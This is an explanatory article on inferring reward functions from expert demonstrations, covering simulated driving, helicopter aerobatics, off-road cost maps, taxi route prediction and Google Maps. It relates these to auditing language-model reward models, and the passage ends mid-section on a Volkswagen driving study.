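# Learning objectives from expert demonstrations in driving, helicopter flight and robotics, and what it teaches about auditing reward models

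## Rewards, demonstrations and controllers

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine learns a skill from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert performing the task. Sometimes engineers train the machine to copy what the expert did. In other cases they infer the expert's goal, express it as a numerical score, and give the score to a program that searches for actions that raise it. Engineers have used this second approach since about 2000 with simulated cars, model helicopters, off-road vehicles and walking robots. Such a score is called a learned objective because people fit it to data about human behaviour or judgement instead of writing it by hand. The companies that train language models such as ChatGPT also use learned objectives, and they also need to know whether an objective rewards what they intended.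 Robot engineers faced this problem earlier, often with objectives short enough to print on one page.

### A car on a three-lane road

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a small driving simulator that is useful for introducing most of the vocabulary. A car travels along a three-lane road at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 miles an hour), faster than all the other cars. It keeps coming up behind traffic and cannot brake, so it can only choose where to steer.

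The *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here means the car's lane and the positions of the cars around it. An *action* is a choice open to the controller. The simulated car has five actions. It can steer to any of the three lanes, or leave the road on either side and drive parallel to it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A *dynamics model* predicts how the state changes after an action. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so when the car begins to steer left, the model predicts where it and the cars around it will be a tenth of a second later.

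The *reward function* distinguishes good driving from bad by giving each state or action a number. The controller is meant to maximize the total of these numbers over time, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Some engineers prefer a *cost function*, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. A *planner* is a program that searches for the actions with the highest total reward or lowest total cost, often by using the dynamics model to look ahead. For this task, Abbeel and Ng used a reinforcement learning algorithm, which finds a high-reward policy for a given reward function, and ran it on a simplified version of the road.

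A reward function has to refer to something measurable. Abbeel and Ng used 15 *features*, or measured properties of the state. Five of them record where the car is: left lane, middle lane, right lane, off the road to the left, off the road to the right. The other ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to whole car lengths, and a distance of zero means a collision. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that says how much it counts. The reward is the weighted sum

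R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(s),

where φ₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s and w₁ is its weight. The average discounted total of each feature that a policy accumulates makes up the policy's *feature expectations*. Multiplying each of these totals by its weight and adding up the results gives the reward the policy can expect to earn.

Suppose a driving planner receives a reward of 1 for each step in the right lane, 0.5 for each step in the middle lane, −2 for each step off the road, and −20 for a collision. The car is in the right lane and will hit a slower car in ten steps. Staying in the lane gives 10 for the ten steps and −20 for the crash, a total of −10. Driving off the road gives −20. Moving to the middle lane gives 5, ignoring the discount and the time needed to change lanes, so the planner changes lanes. If the engineer instead sets the collision weight to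 −3, staying in the right lane gives 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than 5, and the planner drives into the car ahead. The planner maximizes its reward correctly in both cases. It crashes in the second because the collision weight, though correctly negative, is too small in magnitude.

### Why engineers turned to demonstrations

Highway driving involves many such weights. Abbeel and Ng list keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and pedestrians, driving at a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. As they saw it, a driver may be able to say in English what he wants (their half-serious example is "personal happiness"), but the goal must be written as a function of the state for a program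 to use it.

Engineers therefore adjusted rewards by hand until the machine did what they wanted. Abbeel and Ng considered this a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning. They based this view on conversations with engineers in industry and their own work on several robots, which is fair evidence that the problem was common but weak evidence of how common it was. Their alternative was to learn from demonstrations, much as people teach a young adult to drive by showing them how rather than starting with a reward function. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) similarly notes that experts know how to demonstrate a task even when they have no idea how to program it.

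In aerobatic flight, a pilot can perform manoeuvres that are very hard to specify. In the tic-toc, a helicopter pitches rapidly backward and forward on the spot with its tail toward the ground, like an upside-down pendulum. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) first wrote out a path for the manoeuvre by hand and repeatedly failed to fly it. They then inferred a path from a human pilot's demonstrations, and the helicopter flew it successfully on the first attempt.

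### Three uses of a demonstration

The most direct use is to copy the actions. In *behaviour cloning*, engineers record which action the expert took in each state and train a policy to give the same answer. Osa and colleagues describe an early success, the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University, in which a small neural network turned camera images into steering decisions and drove a vehicle across North America. The network had 30 by 32 input units, five hidden units and 30 output units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, that makes 4,950 connection weights. An engineer can print them all, but each one merely ties a pixel to a hidden unit or a hidden unit to a steering direction, and none of them is the price of leaving the road. What the engineer can usefully look at is the behaviour: the steering direction the network gives for a particular image, or a test drive.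 (A copied policy may also drift into situations that the expert never recorded.)

Another approach is to infer a reward and plan with it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined *inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which derives a policy from a reward. Abbeel and Ng relaxed the assumption of optimality, requiring only that the expert be trying to maximise some weighted sum of known features. They called the wider task of learning from an expert *apprenticeship learning*. Their algorithm looks for policies whose feature expectations match the expert's. An engineer can then examine both the weights and the driving that a planner produces from them. Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations, each of which produced a new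 policy, and picked one by inspecting the driving. Interpreting the weights requires more caution, because Ng and Russell had shown that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

Inferring a reward is attractive because the reward can carry over to situations the expert never demonstrated. For example, traffic is different on every drive, but the driver always wants to avoid hitting it. Osa and colleagues describe how engineers recovered a cost function for a four-legged robot's footsteps from expert demonstrations, and could then plan steps on different terrain. Abbeel and Ng tested a version of this idea on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. Their method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while a program that repeated the expert's action on any square the expert had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. The comparison somewhat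 favors inverse reinforcement learning, because the copying program was about as crude as such a program can be, and the true reward was constructed as a weighted sum of exactly the features the algorithm was given.

Engineers can also infer a target path and have the machine track it. This works when the expert is trying to trace a definite shape, such as a loop in the air. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that it does not suit highway driving, because the traffic differs each time and blindly following an earlier path would end in a crash. Coates and colleagues treated several flawed demonstrations of a manoeuvre as noisy recordings of the single path the pilot intended. They could not simply average the recordings, because the pilot flew each attempt at a different pace and the same second of two recordings might belong to different parts of the manoeuvre. The average of several feasible paths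 may also be one that no helicopter can fly. Their algorithm aligned the recordings in time and inferred a path consistent with a model of the helicopter's dynamics. Engineers can plot the inferred path over the demonstrations. In one such plot, the inferred loops are rounder and more regular than any the pilot flew.

A controller that tracks a path still uses a reward function, but only to penalise deviation from the path, and the engineers choose it themselves. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) found that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked well, which they thought was probably because the inferred path was already so close to one the helicopter could fly. This was often not the case with hand-written paths. Most of what the helicopter system had learned about the pilot's intention was therefore in the path, which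 a person could look at.

### Three senses of "inspectable"

People may mean quite different things when they call a learned objective inspectable, and a system can be inspectable in one sense but opaque in another.

They may mean that someone can *read the parameters*, meaning look at the numbers inside the system and understand what each one does. This is possible for the 15 weights of the simulated car but not for the 4,950 weights of the steering network. Even a reviewer who understands each parameter can miss a problem, though. In the invented example above, a reviewer who saw a collision weight of −3 would see that collisions are penalized, as they should be. To notice the danger, he would have to compare that weight with the lane weights and work out how many steps in the right lane would offset the penalty for a crash.

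Or they may mean that someone can *view the behaviour before deployment*, by running the policy in a simulator or plotting the machine's planned path. This doesn't require readable parameters and works just as well for a neural network, but it does require a good simulator. Abbeel and colleagues reported that their baseline dynamics model, which was accurate enough in level flight, made errors of up to 3g in vertical acceleration during some aggressive manoeuvres. Simulating those manoeuvres with that model would have given poor evidence about the real flight.

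The remaining sense is that someone can *trace a failure to one component*. Suppose the car hits another vehicle. The sensors may have missed it, the dynamics model may have misjudged the gap, the planner may have stopped its search too early, or the collision weight may have been too small. If these parts are separate, an engineer can record each one's output and find the one that went wrong. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional robot as a graph of such parts. In its drone example, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the trajectory planner about 10 and the flight controller about 200, and each passes its output to others. The book also describes a shift toward end-to-end models, which learn to go directly from sensor readings to actions and blur the boundaries between seeing, planning and acting. Such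 a model still has to perform those functions in some way, but without a separate planner, an engineer has no plan to check and much less information for locating a fault.

Whenever an autonomous helicopter flight was unsatisfactory, Abbeel and colleagues added the data from that flight to the dynamics model, recomputed the controller and flew again, without changing the target path or the reward. They could do this because the dynamics model was separate from the path and the reward. The rule assumes that the dynamics model was at fault, and it would not have fixed a path that misrepresented what the pilot intended.

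### Comparisons in place of demonstrations

Some tasks are impossible for people to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. People may be unable to steer it through a task but still recognise the right movement. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a neural network to the answers and used its output as the reward. With about an hour of this feedback, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they could not see how to write a reward by hand.

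The *reward model* of a language agent (a language model that carries out tasks) comes from the same procedure, with text in place of video. A person, or another AI system, reads two answers to the same prompt and judges which is better. A neural network r gives each answer a single number, and engineers adjust it until its scores predict the judgements according to the formula

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

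Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means that A wins about 88% of the time. Only the difference matters, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A score of 7 is therefore neither good nor bad on its own, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device. Engineers then use the reward model to score the language model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and it is now one of several stages in training a language model. In the terms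 of the driving example, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The standard setup has no dynamics model, because the answer does not determine the next prompt. The score is typically still a weighted sum, because the last layer of a typical reward model multiplies internal features by weights and adds up the results. However, the network forms these features during training, and they do not come with names like "right lane" or "collision".

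## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

A reward is easiest to infer when engineers choose and name its features beforehand, as Abbeel and Ng did for the simulated car, since that leaves only the weights unknown. Finding the weights still differs from ordinary curve fitting, because a demonstration contains no rewards. A recording shows when the driver moved to the middle lane, but not how much the move was worth to him. An algorithm can only test candidate weights by working out how a planner would drive with them and comparing that driving with the expert's.

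### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng write the weighted sum of features as R(s) = w·φ(s), where w lists the weights and φ(s) the feature values in state s. A policy π with feature expectations μ(π) then has an expected total reward of w·μ(π). Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same expected reward for any weights, even if they drive quite differently from moment to moment. To estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, the program adds up the discounted features along each recorded demonstration and averages the totals. Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute drive to estimate μ_E for each driving style in the simulator.

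The algorithm is a loop:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, t.
3. Stop if t is no larger than a chosen tolerance, ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the collection and go back to step 2.

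The new policy in step 4 is the best possible one for the current weights, so it earns at least as much reward under them as the expert does. Those weights therefore no longer give the expert a higher reward than every policy in the collection, and step 2 has to produce different ones. The weights must also have a length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most 1. Without this limit, the program could widen any margin by multiplying all the weights by a large number.

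The loop ends with feature totals close to the expert's, and this closeness is enough to guarantee good performance. Let w* be the expert's true weights, which nobody knows, and suppose that their absolute values add up to at most 1. If a policy π has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| = |w*·(μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

≤ 1 × ε = ε.

The left side is the difference in total reward between the policy and the expert. The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, under which w·μ can never exceed the product of the lengths of w and μ. Because the bound holds for every allowed w*, the engineer doesn't need to find the true weights to get near-expert performance.

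Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems about the procedure. The first shows that the loop always stops, after a number of iterations that grows slightly faster than the number of features and with the inverse square of the tolerance, ε. The second gives a number of demonstrations that is enough to produce, with any chosen probability, a policy that performs within ε of the expert. This number grows in much the same way, and neither depends on the number of states. However, the bound on demonstrations is very conservative. For 15 features, an average loss of at most 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations, whereas the driving experiment used one per style. The evidence that the simulated car learned to drive as shown therefore comes almost entirely from watching it rather than from the theorem.

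Someone also has to choose the final policy. The loop produces a collection of policies, and the theory guarantees only that at least one comes within ε of the expert. Which one depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so Abbeel and Ng picked the car's policy by inspecting the driving. A refinement reduces the number of policies to inspect to one more than the number of features, or 16 for the car. Alternatively, a program can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals close to the expert's. The guarantee covers this mixture only on average. For example, a mixture of one policy that always keeps right and another that never does can match a driver who keeps right half the time, although no single drive looks like his.

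The guarantee also covers only rewards made from the chosen features. If the true reward contains something else, performance can fall short by an amount proportional to the largest value of the missing part. For example, if a driver cares a lot about cyclists but no feature records them, a policy can match all 15 totals and still pass too close to a bicycle.

### One step by hand

Abbeel and Ng also describe a projection method, which replaces the optimization in step 2 with simple geometry. It treats feature expectations as points in space and tracks one point, μ̄, which represents a mixture of the policies found so far. The weights are the arrow from this point to the expert's point, w = μ_E − μ̄. On their 128-by-128 grid, both versions approached the expert's point at similar rates, with projection slightly faster.

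An invented example has two features, the share of time in the right lane and the share of time in collision. The expert's feature expectations are μ_E = (0.8, 0.0), and the first policy's are (0.2, 0.3). The weights are the expert's values minus the policy's, or (0.6, −0.3). They look sensible, since they reward time in the right lane and penalize time in collision. But if the best policy for these weights has feature expectations of (1.0, 0.1), it earns 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.57, compared with the expert's 0.48, by always staying in the right lane, even though it spends 10% of the time in collision.

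The program now looks for the point closest to the expert on the line through the two policies. The step from the old policy to the new one is (0.8, −0.2), and the step from the old policy to the expert is (0.6, −0.3). This gives

share of the new policy = (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.54 / 0.68 ≈ 0.794

μ̄ = (0.2, 0.3) + 0.794 × (0.8, −0.2) ≈ (0.835, 0.141)

w = (0.8, 0.0) − (0.835, 0.141) = (−0.035, −0.141).

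The distance to the expert has fallen from 0.67 to 0.15, so the mixture's performance is now much closer to the expert's, whatever the true weights are. The right-lane weight has turned negative, even though the expert spends 80% of his time in that lane, because the weights reflect the remaining mismatch between the mixture and the expert. The mixture is in the right lane 83.5% of the time, slightly more than the expert, so the new weights penalize time there.

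If an engineer mistook these weights for the driver's values and gave them to a planner, the best possible policy would never crash but would also never enter the right lane, because both weights are negative. Its feature expectations are therefore (0, 0). If the program adds this policy to the collection and projects again, the weights become about (0.022, −0.132). The right-lane weight is then positive again, so its sign has changed twice even though the driver's preferences stayed the same.

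Abbeel and Ng state that their theory makes no guarantee about any set of weights, although the weights behind their chosen driving policies generally made intuitive sense. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) advise against judging a learned reward by how close its values are to the true ones, because two rewards that differ in only a few situations can produce very different behaviour. They prefer to measure how much less true reward the resulting policy earns than the expert does. This requires knowing the true reward, so it works in constructed tests but not on a real driver.

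### Maximum margin planning

Many outdoor robots plan routes on a cost map, which assigns a cost to driving over each patch of ground. A formula computes these costs from sensed features such as slope, vegetation and height. At the time of *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006), engineers usually tuned this formula by hand. Ratliff and colleagues instead had an expert draw good paths on maps and looked for weights in the formula that would make a planner choose those paths. Their method yields one set of weights and one path per map, so nobody has to pick from a collection of policies.

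The central requirement is that the expert's path must be cheaper than every other path, and by a wider margin the worse the other path is:

cost of expert's path ≤ cost of other path − loss of other path + slack.

The *loss* measures how far a path departs from the expert's, for instance by counting the squares it visits that the expert did not. The *slack* is the amount by which the requirement may be broken, and the program penalizes its use. Another penalty keeps the weights small, since otherwise the program could satisfy the margin by scaling up a tiny difference in cost.

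Suppose an expert follows a road for ten squares instead of taking a six-square shortcut over grass. If each road square costs 1 and each grass square 1.5, the expert's path costs 10 and the shortcut 9, so the planner takes the shortcut. The shortcut has a loss of 6, so it has to cost at least 6 more than the expert's path, or 16. If road stays at 1, grass then has to cost at least 2.67 per square. At 1.7 the planner would already follow the road, but the shortcut would cost only 0.2 more, and on a slightly different map the planner might choose the grass again.

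A map has too many paths to check one by one, so Ratliff and colleagues subtract the loss from the cost map during training, which lowers the cost of wrong squares, and then run an ordinary planner. If the expert's path still has the lowest cost, it meets the requirement against every other path. If it doesn't, the program raises the weights of features that the planned path uses more than the expert's, lowers the weights of those it uses less, and plans again.

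In one experiment, researchers trained the system twice on the same satellite image, first with a single example path that followed a road and then with one that kept to the trees. On a part of the map not used in training, the planner stayed on roads after the first example and among trees after the second. Another experiment used laser measurements taken from a helicopter to compare the method with a classifier that predicted the next step directly. The classifier typically got between 70% and 85% of individual steps right, but its paths matched the expert's poorly.

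For comparison, a trainer also marked regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and the program learned a cost map from these labels. The trainer knew how the planner worked and had seen the maximum margin method's cost maps. The resulting map looked right, but the planner's paths were considerably worse than with the maximum margin method. A person looking at a cost map can see that buildings have a high cost and roads a low one. It is much harder to see whether 30 squares of road have a lower total cost than 12 of grass, and this decides the route. The maximum margin method lets engineers add rules for comparisons they know to be important, such as "this area must cost at least twice as much as that one".

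The slack lets the method tolerate imperfect demonstrations. If an expert takes a clumsy detour, the program can accept a penalty instead of changing all the weights to justify it. Ratliff and colleagues also softened the loss near the expert's path, so that a path a few squares away counted as almost correct. They describe the method as agnostic about whether the expert has a reward function at all, so its weights are best read as planner settings that reproduce the examples, not as estimates of what the expert values. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, extends the approach to non-linear cost functions, which engineers used for off-road driving.

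*Learning to Search* also criticizes matching feature totals. On real problems, hardly any optimal policy reproduces the expert's totals exactly, because the expert is imperfect and the engineers' model leaves things out. Infinitely many random mixtures of policies do, but these can behave very differently from one another.

### Maximum entropy and the probability of a path

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) kept the idea of matching the expert's totals and added a rule for choosing among the many ways to match them. Its companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), shows why such a rule is needed with the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both figures by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but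 one, and on that trip drives in circles on the interstate for the rest of the miles. This model fits the totals but assumes an absurdly specific way of reaching them.

Their rule is to choose the probability distribution over paths with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The model then favours no path more than the feature totals require. For a road network, where a turn always leads to the same road, the result is a simple formula:

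P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z,

where f lists the path's feature totals and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely. If one route's reward is 2 higher than another's, it is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. With only two routes, this is exactly the sigmoid formula that engineers use to train reward models from pairs of answers.

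To fit the weights, the program looks for those that make the recorded trips most probable. The direction in which to change them is

expert's feature totals − model's expected feature totals.

If the drivers used 136 miles of interstate and the model predicts 100, the program raises the reward for interstate miles. When the totals match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. On a road network, the search has no false peaks where it could get stuck. A city has too many routes to list, so the program works backward from the destination, adding up exp(reward) for all ways of finishing the trip from each road. It turns these sums into a probability for each turn, then works forward from the start to calculate the expected use of each road.

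The model can accommodate an imperfect expert because it gives every path some probability and makes poor choices less likely. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistent the drivers are. Doubling all the weights leaves the best route unchanged but raises the odds in the example from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1. The ratios between weights express trade-offs, such as how many extra miles a driver accepts to avoid a left turn. Errors that vary from trip to trip mostly make the model's predictions less certain. But if most drivers avoid a good road out of habit, the model can't distinguish the habit from a preference, so it penalizes the road's features more heavily.

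The original method was only approximate for machines whose actions have random outcomes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by letting each action depend only on what the expert could have known at the time. To test the method on flawed demonstrations, they simulated five 100-step flights of a hovering helicopter, adding noise to an ideal controller's actions. A controller built from the maximum margin costs did badly by the true cost function, because no cost function makes such flights optimal. The one built from the maximum entropy costs did better than the demonstrations. The test suits the maximum entropy method because the added noise is much like the errors it assumes, and a pilot who makes the same mistake on every flight would be a harder case.

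### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to learn how experienced drivers choose routes, which are often not the fastest ones. They cite earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 trips by 102 drivers followed the fastest route found by a commercial planner. For their own study, they put GPS loggers in the cars of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks and recorded over 100,000 miles. The drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience. The researchers matched the recordings to a map with more than 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too noisy or too circular. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

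The model had 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. Given only the start and destination of a test trip, each method had to predict the route:

| Method | Average distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn probabilities | 77.7% | 50.8% |
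| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The turn-by-turn model gives each choice at a junction a probability based on the best route that follows it, so equally good routes can get different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them share their first road. The model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and these figures can change on the return trip. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

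The differences between the methods are statistically significant but not large, and all three learned models beat the fastest-route rule. Ziebart and colleagues evaluated how well the models predict taxi drivers' behavior because, as they acknowledge in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the quality of a recommended route is hard to assess.

They also converted the learned costs into seconds by setting the cost of an interstate mile to about 55 seconds, the time it takes to drive at 65 miles an hour. Each additional road segment, for example, adds 1.4 seconds, which counts against routes made up of many short streets. Someone who knows the city can judge whether such a figure is plausible, which is hardly possible with a weight without units.

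In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the researchers added features for accidents, congestion, road closures, the time of day and the day of the week. The average overlap rose to 82.6%, and the share of trips with a 90% match rose to 61.0%. Some of this improvement may come from training on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. They isolated the effect of the added information better for individual turns, where it raised accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2%. Many of the new weights are easy to interpret, such as the extra penalty on interstates during rush hour. But the researchers also gave every road segment its own feature, to capture influences that the other features missed. A high penalty on one street shows that drivers avoid it but doesn't explain why.

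### The same methods on Google Maps

Google later compared these approaches on a much larger scale in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), using 110 million training routes and a worldwide network of some 200 million road segments. The researchers first tested the methods in nine cities and counted how often the predicted route exactly matched the driver's. With the reward as a simple weighted sum of features, maximum margin planning matched 42.4% of car trips and maximum entropy matched 45.2%. Travel times and penalties hand-tuned by engineers matched 42.7%, so the maximum margin method did no better than manual tuning.

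Adding a separate parameter for every road raised the figures to 48.5% and 49.2%. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network that used the same general features hardly changed them. In this study, letting the reward distinguish individual roads mattered more than the choice between the two inference methods. A hybrid method performed best. It treats the first ten steps of a route as maximum entropy does and assumes the best route from there on. With the largest reward model, it matched 50.3% of trips.

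The reward for each road also helped the researchers find errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Routes based on the hand-tuned costs therefore took a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the gated road, so training gave its reward a large positive adjustment that cancelled the mistake. Reading that adjustment as a preference would wrongly suggest that drivers especially like the road. Training penalizes non-zero adjustments, so unusual ones stand out, and the researchers found that these often indicated bad data.

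The researchers warn that some learned rewards will not reflect what travellers want, even though they removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths. Google also collected the trips only from people who had navigation switched on, so some drivers were presumably following the app's suggestions. A high learned reward for a road may then partly reflect the routes that Google Maps was already recommending.

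## What the learned weights say and what they leave open

A learned reward is easy to misread even when it is far smaller than Google's. Abbeel and Ng's simulated car is a good example to study because they published some of the learned weights, the behaviour those weights produced, and a description of what each driver had been trying to do.

### Five drivers in the simulator

One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver's highest priority was to avoid collisions. After that, he preferred the right lane, then the middle lane, then the left lane, then off the road. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" kept to the right lane and went off the road to avoid cars in it, while "right lane nasty" drove off the road on the right and came back to hit them. The "middle lane" driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the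 traffic, so he hit every car in that lane.

These are the weights behind the policies that Abbeel and Ng selected:

| Style | Collision | Off road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
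| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Most of the learned weights have sensible signs. For the nice driver, collisions and leaving the road have negative weights, and the lane weights follow the order he described. The collision weights are clearly positive for both drivers who wanted to hit cars. The learned policies' driving also resembled the demonstrations. The nice policy spent 60.4% of its time in the right lane, compared with the driver's 59.8%, and 0.01% of its time in collision. The nasty policy was in collision 13.3% of the time, more than the driver's 11.7%.

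The sizes of the weights are harder to defend. Each step in the right lane gives the nice policy 0.0240 more reward than a step in the middle lane, so about three such steps make up for one step of collision (0.0767 / 0.0240 ≈ 3.2). If a collision lasts one second, or ten steps, the planner should accept up to 3.2 seconds in the middle lane to avoid it. A driver whose highest priority is avoiding collisions would not set that limit. The policy still drove well, presumably because getting around a car in this simulator seldom took that long. In denser traffic, the same weights might lead the planner to choose a collision over a longer stay in the middle lane.

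The weights learned from the middle lane driver include a slightly positive one for collisions, 0.0094, although he was indifferent to other cars. This does no harm in the simulator. A single step in the right lane instead of the middle lowers the reward by 1.32, as much as about 140 steps of collision add, so the planner will never leave its lane to hit someone. But if an engineer gave these weights to a car that could brake, the planner could stay in the middle lane and either hit the car ahead or follow it. The lane weights would then be the same for both options, and the collision weight might lead the planner to hit the car.

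Other entries rank options that the driver never tried. The middle lane driver never left his lane, yet the weights learned from him penalize driving in the right lane (−0.5099) far more than driving off the road on the right (−0.0154). A planner using these weights would drive onto the grass if it had to leave the middle lane.

A pattern in the table suggests why. The five position weights in each row add up to zero, apart from rounding. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the shares of time it spends in them add up to 1 for the driver and for any policy. The algorithm builds its weights from differences between these shares (as in the projection step), which must therefore add up to zero. A strongly negative weight on the right lane means that the driver used that lane less than the policies the program had tried so far, though he may not have disliked it. The off-road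 weights are probably close to zero because those policies rarely left the road either.

### The nine weights that are missing

Abbeel and Ng printed only six of the 15 weights, to save space. The other nine are for nonzero distances to the closest car. On the printed weights alone, the "right lane nasty" policy should never leave the right lane, because it earns slightly more there than off the road (0.0590 against 0.0564) and can also hit cars. But it spent 73% of its time off the road. The cause is either the nine unprinted weights or the simplified version of the road on which the program computed the policy.

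One version of the algorithm limits the length of the weight vector to 1, and its best solution always reaches that limit. The nice driver's six printed weights have a length of only 0.09. If he was trained with this version, at least one of the missing weights must be 0.33 or more in size, over four times the collision weight. The penalty for a crash would then depend mostly on the car lengths just before and after it, which the table doesn't cover. The middle lane driver's six printed weights have a length of 0.999, so his missing weights would hardly matter.

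The table may also contain an error. The "right lane nice" driver spent 70.58% of his time in the right lane and 29.08% off the road, and the "right lane nasty" driver has exactly the same two figures reversed. Two separate drives of 1,200 steps would rarely match so precisely.

The policies behaved as intended. Still, a reviewer who approved the nice driver's reward because its weights had the right signs would have missed how much crashes counted relative to lanes, as well as most of the information the car had about distance.

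### Trade-offs in a parking lot

In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) applied inferred weights to a robotic car in a parking lot. Planners for this kind of task often use complex cost functions to find a route and smooth the resulting path. Abbeel and colleagues inferred the trade-offs between the terms from a few demonstrations instead of tuning them by hand, and concluded that their algorithm could find good trade-offs. Cars move slowly in parking lots, so this was a forgiving test.

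A small set of demonstrations can leave some weights almost undetermined, but engineers can rule out the most nonsensical values in advance. They can forbid negative costs in a planner that looks for the lowest-cost path. If a metre of driving had a negative cost, the planner could lower the total without limit by driving in circles. Engineers could also require driving in reverse to cost at least as much as driving forward. Without this rule, if the demonstrations contain too little reversing to reveal its cost, the program might settle on a low one and the car might reverse across the parking lot.

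When constraints of this kind stop the program from making a learned weight negative, the weight's positive sign reflects the engineers' opinion and is not evidence about the driver.

In the simulator, a similar rule that collisions must never earn a reward would have ruled out the middle lane driver's positive collision weight of 0.0094. It would also have made the nasty driver impossible to imitate, which would be an advantage in a real car. But it would not have changed the nice driver's weight of −0.0767, which already had the correct sign. To correct the size of that weight, an engineer has to constrain the ratio between weights, for example by requiring a larger penalty for one step of collision than for 1,000 steps in the wrong lane.

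### Learned and hand-tuned weights on real roads

In 2015, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard learned driving styles from motorway driving, for a planner that handled one driving task at a time. In *Driving with Style* (2019), a study at Volkswagen, Rosbach, James and colleagues used a planner for city traffic that handles everything from lane following to emergency stops. They gave the planner a weighted sum of 12 features and learned the weights with the maximum entropy method. Seven of the features describe the car's motion, such as acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and the difference from the target speed. Others describe the road, including the distance to the lane centre and the curb, and areas such as zebra crossings where the car may have to stop.

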